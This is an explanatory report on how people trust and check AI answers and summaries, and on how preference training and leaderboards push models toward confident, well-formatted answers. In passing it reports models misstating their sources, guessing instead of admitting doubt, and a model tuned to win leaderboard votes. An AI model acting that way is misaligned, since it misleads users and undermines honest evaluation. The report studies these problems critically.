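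Li and Aral found that colouring uncertain claims lowered trust in the answers. Some of that loss may have been justified, because orange marked claims that conflicted with other evidence online. They did not ask people to separate true claims from false ones. More worryingly, people who saw the colours spent about five seconds less on each answer. They seem to have trusted the answers less without examining them more closely.

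Some of Google's answers contradicted the pages they linked to. One answer said that a vaccine booster given every ten years was for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. The link might have reassured a 50-year-old that she didn't need the booster, but she could have found the mistake by opening it.

### Opening the link

The experiments on links seem to disagree because they measured different things and used different kinds of links. The studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral measured trust, and many of their links were random or broken. Kim and colleagues measured which answers people followed, and their links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages. Those pages could correct Theta's mistakes, but only for people who opened them.

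The results for people who opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and for those who didn't, fit this explanation:

| Links | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Available, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Available, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People who opened a link did better whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. They also spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. But they had chosen to open the link, so they may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. They still followed 63% of the wrong answers, perhaps because they skimmed the page or opened the least useful of the three links.

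Links reassured people in this experiment too. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although 68% of them had followed Theta's mistake. But unopened links did not make people follow more wrong answers. The evidence that unopened links reassure readers comes from ratings of trust and confidence, and it's unclear how often that reassurance leads to harm.

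A designer has to weigh the errors a source link prevents when readers open it against any it causes by reassuring those who don't. Suppose 10% of readers open the link, and doing so reduces the share of them who follow a wrong answer from 80% to 50%. That prevents 3 followed errors per 100 readers. The link would do more harm than good only if its presence raised the share who follow the wrong answer among the other 90% by more than 3.3 percentage points. If the linked page is missing or repeats the mistake, opening the link prevents nothing, but its presence can still reassure readers.

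Most people in the online experiment (189 of 308) never opened a link. Kim and colleagues suggest placing links above the explanation or making them more prominent. Observing people directly can give a misleading picture of how often they check sources. Participants opened sources 64% of the time in the study where researchers watched them use ChatGPT, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

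### Reasoning on display

Chatbots increasingly display step-by-step reasoning with their answers. This reasoning may not match how the model reached the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how 68 people responded to such reasoning on simple factual questions.

Participants accepted 89% of the answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 23 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

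The content of the reasoning mattered more. Participants accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained a mistake. A closing sentence about certainty had a similar influence, with participants accepting 96% of answers when it expressed certainty about the reasoning and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers added these sentences to both correct and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate whether the reasoning was correct.

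Readers who reject an answer because they notice a flaw in its reasoning may be rejecting a correct answer. In one example, the chatbot correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning placed Miami in California.

Participants said they wanted separate steps so that they could see where an answer went wrong. That makes sense for a calculation, such as a child's dose based on weight, because the reader can check the multiplication. Separate steps help less with the paracetamol limit, which the reader has to look up. Every answer in Sun and colleagues' experiment included reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether showing it is better than leaving it out.

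### Tools for checking an answer

A checking tool can show readers the relevant evidence instead of linking to a whole page. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US adults to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study of a threatened bird took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. The researchers gave one group the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third an explanation from a second AI.

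The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the AI explanation. But the AI explanation made people far more accepting. The last two columns below are approximate calculations from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates:

| Tool | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
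| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with all three tools (d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0), so the AI explanation mostly made them less cautious. It saved time and stopped them from rejecting right answers, but it led them to accept more than twice as many wrong answers as the full article did. At a 2% error rate, the full article would be the better choice if following a wrong answer did at least 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, leaving aside the extra time it takes.

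The instructions to the second AI probably made the problem worse. The researchers told participants that it would say whether it thought each answer was correct, but they had asked it to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out mistakes anyway, but a tool told to look for them might do much better. The second AI was also a small model, GPT-OSS 20B, and stronger models are now available.

The choice of tool mattered most for complicated answers. For short facts such as a location, people were about equally accurate with the full article, a few paragraphs or the AI explanation. For lists and summaries, they did better with the full article than with the AI explanation. A few paragraphs may leave out something that a reader needs to judge a summary, and people given the paragraphs tended to reject too many answers.

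These results apply to people who use the tools, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who seemed not to have consulted the evidence. In ordinary use, some readers would ignore the evidence, and a fast tool might attract people who would never open a full article.

A different kind of tool shows how a chatbot calculated a figure. Law, Li and colleagues built one for data about visits to online shops (*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 2026). In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out. Hovering over the figure opens a panel showing that, of mobile visitors from South Africa, 67.3% added an item and 36% went on to the checkout. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all these visitors. Among those who had added an item, about 47% left, so a manager who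 took 31.3% to be that share would underestimate the problem.

Law and colleagues tested the panels in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained errors, and people rated the incorrect claims as less accurate with the panels than with computer code or no explanation. Designers would want both effects, but they come from separate experiments, which measured perceived accuracy, not decisions.

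The panels work because the system can record each step of its own calculation. A paracetamol limit comes from a document rather than a calculation, so the closest equivalent would be to show the relevant line of the official leaflet next to the chatbot's "6 grams". The man with toothache would then see the correct limit without opening a link.

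## What readers take away from AI summaries

The man with toothache can catch the chatbot's mistake because "6 grams" contradicts the number on his packet. A mistaken belief from an AI summary can be harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be true. An AI summary condenses one or more sources, such as a scientific paper, a product review or a page of search results. It has to leave out most of the source, and someone who reads only the summary may draw a conclusion that the full text would not support.

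### How true sentences mislead

Suppose an AI system summarises a web page about paracetamol. It could mislead a reader in four ways without making a false statement:

- It could drop a condition, by giving the limit of 4 grams a day but not the advice that people with liver disease may need less.
- It could widen a claim, by turning "helped adults with tension headaches in one trial" into "relieves headaches".
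- It could change the emphasis, by spending four sentences on pain relief and half a sentence on liver damage when the page gives them equal space.
- It could put the conclusion first, by opening with "Paracetamol is safe for most people" and leaving the exceptions for the end, which a hurried reader may never reach.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives a real example. After a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes, researchers concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. Meta's model Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease.

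Imagine that the mother of a 15-year-old boy with type 2 diabetes reads only the model's sentence:

| Limit in the trial's conclusion | In the summary | What she might believe |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison was with a placebo | Missing | The drug works better than the one he takes now |
| The result covers 26 weeks | Missing | It will keep working for years |
| The drug had no effect on BMI | Missing | It will help him lose weight |

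The last belief is easy to form because dulaglutide belongs to a class of drugs best known for weight loss. The summary also contains the word "safe", though the trial's conclusion contains no equivalent.

The model could have kept all three limits in a sentence only eight words longer: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their BMI."

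### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a "generic", which describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "many", as in "statins reduce heart attacks"
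- a result in the present tense, such as "the drug works" instead of "the drug worked"
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should consider the drug".

Across all the abstracts, the odds of finding a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the originals. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 contained a broad conclusion to begin with:

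| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw a broad conclusion. Across the models, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. Telling the models to work step by step made no clear difference. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, cut the odds by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

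People who summarise research can exaggerate too, so the researchers also compared AI summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. For the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. These experts set a high standard for comparison, since a university press office might exaggerate much more.

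The percentages measure how often summaries used broad wording, not how often readers misunderstood them. In one counted change, a model wrote that caffeinated coffee "does not" cause more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". That change would harm few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim, which it sometimes does. Omitting the trial's length and its effect on weight is more serious, and the study does not give a separate rate for such omissions.

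### How readers interpret a broad claim

A change of tense affects how widely readers think a result applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

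Past-tense conclusions scored just 0.05 points higher for credibility than generics, while hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower. A chatbot that reported trials in the past tense could therefore narrow readers' interpretations without making the report less convincing. However, these averages include answers from two AI models, and the past tense narrowed ordinary readers' interpretations less than those of psychologists and biomedical researchers.

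Ordinary readers also interpreted the generics more broadly than specialists did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers. A doctor who reads that dulaglutide "is effective" may wonder how long the trial lasted and what the comparison drug was. The boy's mother is less likely to wonder about these, so a sentence that is harmless in a summary for doctors can mislead her.

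Newer models may still favour broad conclusions. In Peters and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as applying even more widely than ordinary readers did. Asked how best to report a typical positive result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek, like most of the people, preferred "this study suggests". The researchers did not ask these models to summarise anything, so the result shows a preference and not an error rate. Models have also changed since both studies. Claude's lower rates in the earlier study suggest that a developer can avoid much of the problem.

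Some exaggeration in AI summaries starts in the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one language model and found that, in some fields, it interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. An AI system that cannot get past a journal's paywall may have only the abstract to work from. Its summary could then be faithful to the abstract but still state the result more strongly than the full paper does.

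### When a summary changes the tone of a review

Summaries can alter tone as well as scope. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries changed the overall sentiment of their source in 26% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. In 10% of cases, the summary favoured the early part of the source. If a headlamp review starts by praising the beam and ends by saying the strap snapped, a summary that favours the beginning could make the review sound like a recommendation.

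The researchers then tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university and the researchers both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means readers of the summaries were 62% more likely to say they would buy (84 ÷ 52 = 1.62).

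The size of the effect depends on which summaries people saw. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. An earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives a breakdown for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Adding up its categories shows how often each model's summary was more or less favourable than the review:

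| Model | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

So these models did not generally make products sound better, and one of them more often made products sound worse. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries fully reversed a review from negative to positive. If reversals affected 2% of summaries and each raised the share of willing buyers by 32 percentage points, they would raise the share across all summaries by about 0.6 points. The experiment is better evidence of how a reversed summary affects the person who reads it than of the effect across all summaries. That reader cannot know that the customer disliked the headlamp unless she opens the review.

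The study is also a limited guide to current products. Most of its models were small, the largest openly available one had 27 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old. Participants said what they would buy but spent no money. The team tried 18 remedies, including one that summarises the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and then joins the results. Some helped particular models with particular tasks, but none worked for all models and tasks.

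### A misleading headline above an accurate article

The summary may still affect how people remember the source, even if they go on to read it. The best evidence for this comes from newspaper headlines. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people accurate articles under headlines that emphasised either the main point or a minor one.

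Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes a study in which 51 students read articles and then answered questions about them. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over a longer period. Half of the students saw a headline about the downward trend, and the others saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Both headlines were true. Students who saw the misleading headlines got 46% of the answers right, compared with 58% for the others.

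The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) reproduces an account of the results in which misleading headlines affected readers of factual articles and opinion pieces differently. With factual articles, the headlines made details harder to remember, but readers still drew sound conclusions. With opinion pieces, such as one under a headline suggesting that genetically modified foods are dangerous, readers drew worse conclusions, though their memory for the text did not suffer. One possible reason is that readers noticed and corrected for the mismatch between a headline about rising burglaries and an article about falling ones, but found no such obvious mismatch in the argument about food.

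Ecker and colleagues think that a headline shapes how people interpret everything after it, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression. An AI summary above a list of links could have the same effect on anyone who opens one. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with mock search pages, a summary shifted readers' attitudes towards the view it presented. The comparison with headlines has weaknesses, though. The students were few, and a summary, unlike a headline, has room to mention both the short rise in burglaries and the long fall. Readers may also trust an AI summary more or less than a newspaper headline.

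### Apple's notification summaries

Apple built an iPhone feature that, according to Android Authority, scans a long alert, or several alerts from the same app, and displays a one-sentence AI summary in their place. In December 2024 the feature condensed a BBC alert to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) describes another summary, which changed a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

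The second error shows how dropping one detail can make a true headline false, since a court can issue a warrant without anyone making an arrest. Readers had few ways to notice, because a lock screen has room for little else and people expect an alert from a news app to carry the news organisation's own words. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* reports the broadcaster's complaint that the feature had damaged trust in the BBC's reporting and in news generally.

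Apple first promised a software update that would make it clearer when text was a summary. In the test version that followed in January 2025, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, let people turn them off from the lock screen, and stopped producing them for all news and entertainment apps, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

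Only the last change was sure to prevent another false news alert. Italics help readers who know that they mark AI text, but others will just see a headline in italics. The warning, like other general disclaimers, does not identify which summary is wrong. Apple kept the italics and the warning for summaries from other kinds of app. A bad summary of a group chat, for example, misleads fewer people, and the reader will probably open the messages anyway.

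### How often people open the source

Opening the source would let readers recover the conditions that a summary leaves out, but few of them do so. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary:

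| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries probably caused some of this difference, but the pages with summaries also came from different kinds of searches than the pages without them. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types "bbc news" wants to visit a website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only a line of text, whether or not AI wrote it. Pew Research Center also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some pages may have looked different when people first saw them.

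Readers who leave without clicking save time if the summary is right and complete. But a click rate of 1% greatly weakens the case for relying on source links to correct errors. In the earlier example, a link that 10% of readers opened prevented 3 followed errors per 100 readers. At 1%, it would prevent only 0.3, and it would do more harm than good if its presence made the other readers just 0.3 percentage points more likely to follow the error. That would take little added trust, and links do raise trust in AI answers. People may click more often when they are worried about a symptom than in the average search, which would strengthen the case for links.

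### Learning less from the same facts

People who rely on a summary may also learn less, even when it leaves out nothing important. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's synthesis with people who used ordinary web search. Their abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The people who used a language model developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same.

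In an experiment described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), participants did research and then wrote advice, which 1,501 other people rated without knowing how each writer had done the research. The raters found advice written after using a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. This is stronger evidence than the participants' own reports of how much they had learned, because the raters had no theory to confirm and no experience of the tool.

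Melumad and Yun attribute the deeper knowledge people get from web search to the work of finding sources, comparing them and putting the pieces together. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad suggests that getting a polished synthesis so easily may be what makes knowledge shallower. The effect may be smaller for people with more at stake. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and might have tried harder if they had felt responsible for the result.

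The experiments did not test whether shallower knowledge makes people worse at spotting errors, but it plausibly does. A mother who has read three pages about dulaglutide is more likely to have seen the 26-week limit, and so to doubt a claim that the drug works for years. But someone who only wants to know the maximum dose of paracetamol he can take tonight doesn't need deep knowledge, and a correct summary will serve him better than an hour of reading.

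### A chatbot and a search engine together

Most people could check a chatbot's answers with a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether 199 people would do so while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

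Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and some of them asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's replies, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened.

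People who visited more web pages were no more accurate, possibly because of the choice of questions. Several of the wrong answers missed a condition in the question, just as a bad summary can leave out a condition in its source. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana has a lot of forest, but it is a territory of France. The researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so participants could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. Web search would probably help more with checking a paracetamol dose, because official sources agree on it.

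The researchers suggest consulting other AI systems as a way to check, but the evidence for this advice is weak. Participants who used other AI systems more often were more accurate overall, yet the same person did no better on the questions where they used them more. People who are good at such tasks may simply be more likely to consult other systems.

Half of the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the friendly version, although it had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Only seven participants mentioned the friendliness when they explained how they had decided whom to trust. The sample may be unusual, since most people who began the survey quit when they learned about the tracking extension.

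### When the right answer is in the reply

A good AI answer can fail to help if the reader misunderstands it. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. They asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and to decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some people used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they liked. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the other group.

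In the study's transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations. So about 30 of the 60 points between 95% and 35% were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, often because people left out symptoms that it needed. The other 30 or so were lost afterwards, in what people took from the replies. This split is approximate because the 95% is an average for all three models, while the two-thirds is for GPT-4o alone.

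A reply that mentions the right condition may also mention wrong ones, and the reader then has to choose between them without a doctor's knowledge. Newer models might recover much of the information people leave out by asking about missing symptoms, but how well readers choose depends more on whether the reply makes clear which condition is most likely, which is most dangerous, and what they should do now.

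## Why AI answers look the way they do

Much of a chatbot's style comes from training on people's choices between pairs of answers. When a chatbot puts a wrong dose in bold, adds three bullet points and expresses no doubt, its developer probably never wrote a rule requiring this. Other features are product decisions. For example, the line "AI can make mistakes" under the text box is normally part of the app rather than the model's output.

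### From a slight preference to a habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then to imitate examples of helpful replies. Developers often refine it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A separate "reward model" learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
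3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Reward models commonly use a formula in which the gap between two scores, r, sets the chance that a rater would choose answer A over answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters see two answers with the same paracetamol dose, one in bold and one in ordinary type, and choose the bold one 60% of the time. The gap between their scores is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training would keep favouring bold even after 60% of answers contained it, because bold would still raise the score. The main restraint is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under idealised assumptions, training multiplies the odds of using bold by e^(0.41 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model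 that used bold in half of its answers would end up using it in 98%, whether or not the dose was right.

### Bold type and lists when the facts are the same

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers that differed only in format. They took answers containing a feature such as bold type, removed it and left the rest alone, making 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored format would choose each version about half the time. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the version with the feature:

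| AI judge | Bold | List | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

Most of the judges strongly favoured bold, but they differed on lists and links. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, ignored lists but almost always chose bold.

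People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 votes from the website Chatbot Arena, the answers visitors chose averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the ones they rejected. The chosen answers also contained more bold type and lists, although GPT-4's preference for these features was generally stronger. The human votes are weaker evidence of format bias because the answers also differed in content, and the longer ones may have been better.

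A few hundred biased comparisons can shift a reward model's preferences toward lists or bold type. Zhang and colleagues removed answers containing lists from their training data, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. These made up 0.7% of the data and raised the figure to 77.5%. The same amount of biased data about bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

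The researchers then used such reward models to train language models, which began using more bold type and lists. The increase was larger when the language model kept producing new answers for scoring during training. Removing the biased examples meant discarding 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. Training the reward model to score format separately from quality worked better, cutting the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53% with little loss of accuracy.

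These were 2024 models, and newer ones can be biased against long answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one right. The right answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model was more likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose it when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

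Shorter answers in 2026 may therefore be no more reliable a sign of accuracy than longer ones were in 2024. But Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not check whether language models trained with them develop the same tendencies.

### Why answers seldom express doubt

Preference training can also discourage a model from admitting doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, replies that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and replies that expressed doubt scored −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, the gap between the plain and doubtful averages implies that the plain reply would be preferred more than 99% of the time.

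The human raters whose choices trained the reward model had a much weaker preference, choosing texts that expressed doubt only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because those texts also differed in content, but it fits the pattern of training turning a slight preference into a strong one.

Raters were biased against expressions of doubt, but they did not favour expressions of certainty. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain replies about 90% of the time, as often as on replies that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain". Removing "I'm not sure" therefore makes an answer sound confident, even if nothing in it expresses certainty.

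Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions with it expressed certainty more often. This supports the explanation that preference training makes models sound more certain, although developers may have changed other things between versions.

The bias against doubt has outlasted the preference for length. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", using the reward model from the 2024 study and four newer ones. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Hedging right answers also made the reward models less likely to choose them over wrong ones, reducing accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

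This bias may be fairly easy to correct. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in those numbers that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then removed it before the model calculated its score. The corrected models tended to favour a hedge on questions they had got wrong and a direct answer on questions they had got right. Their average accuracy on a broader test stayed at 70.1%. The same method did not stop the models from favouring answers that agreed with a mistaken user.

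Recent language models still state most of their mistakes without a hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, which Kelly and colleagues' results had left uncertain.

But hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, on questions that were evidently hard. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing and far below what Steyvers and colleagues found for older models' internal probabilities.

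Some questions in the 2026 study lacked information needed to answer them, such as which person or place the user meant. The models sometimes asked for it, but when they answered instead, they first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 cases. A health equivalent would be giving a dose without mentioning the assumption that the patient is an adult.

### Leaderboards that correct for style

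Public rankings give developers another reason to produce answers that look good. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In August 2024 its researchers began publishing a ranking that tries to remove the effect of style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The standard ranking gives each model a score that best predicts its wins and losses. The corrected ranking also estimates how much longer answers and more headings, bold type or lists improve a model's chances, and it gives the model less credit for wins that its style would predict.

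The difference in length between two answers is measured as (a − b) ÷ (a + b), where a and b are their lengths. A 20-word difference therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 words, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 words. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

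In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. Emojis had almost no effect. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Bold type had a small effect on human voters but a large one on AI judges, though the two studies measured it differently.

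Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may win because it contains a useful explanation, in which case correcting for length also removes credit for some real quality. Only an experiment that changed the style and kept the content the same could separate the effects of the two.

A ranking based on votes also gives developers a reason to build models that please voters. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that was customised to appeal to human preferences. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The model was among those that fell when the ranking was corrected for style and tone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies also tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores.

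Style correction has since become routine. By late October 2026, the corrected ranking was Arena's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena also began correcting some votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

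These corrections reduce the reward for style in the published ranking, but voters still see the style and respond to it. A model trained on uncorrected votes can still learn to win them with longer answers. The corrections also don't help voters notice a wrong dose.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare models on tests with known answers, and most of these tests score "I don't know" as a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit,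 but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing false claims.

Better training data would not remove all such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a pet's birthday, which no model could work out from patterns in other text. A model asked for that date can either guess or answer "I don't know."

The researchers propose giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is L, a model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. Answering pays only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L):

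| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

They also want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious.

A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how scoring affects a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, and says it doesn't know if the two answers disagree. The researchers tried this with four models on 4,326 factual questions. The error rates below follow from the scores they report:

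| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
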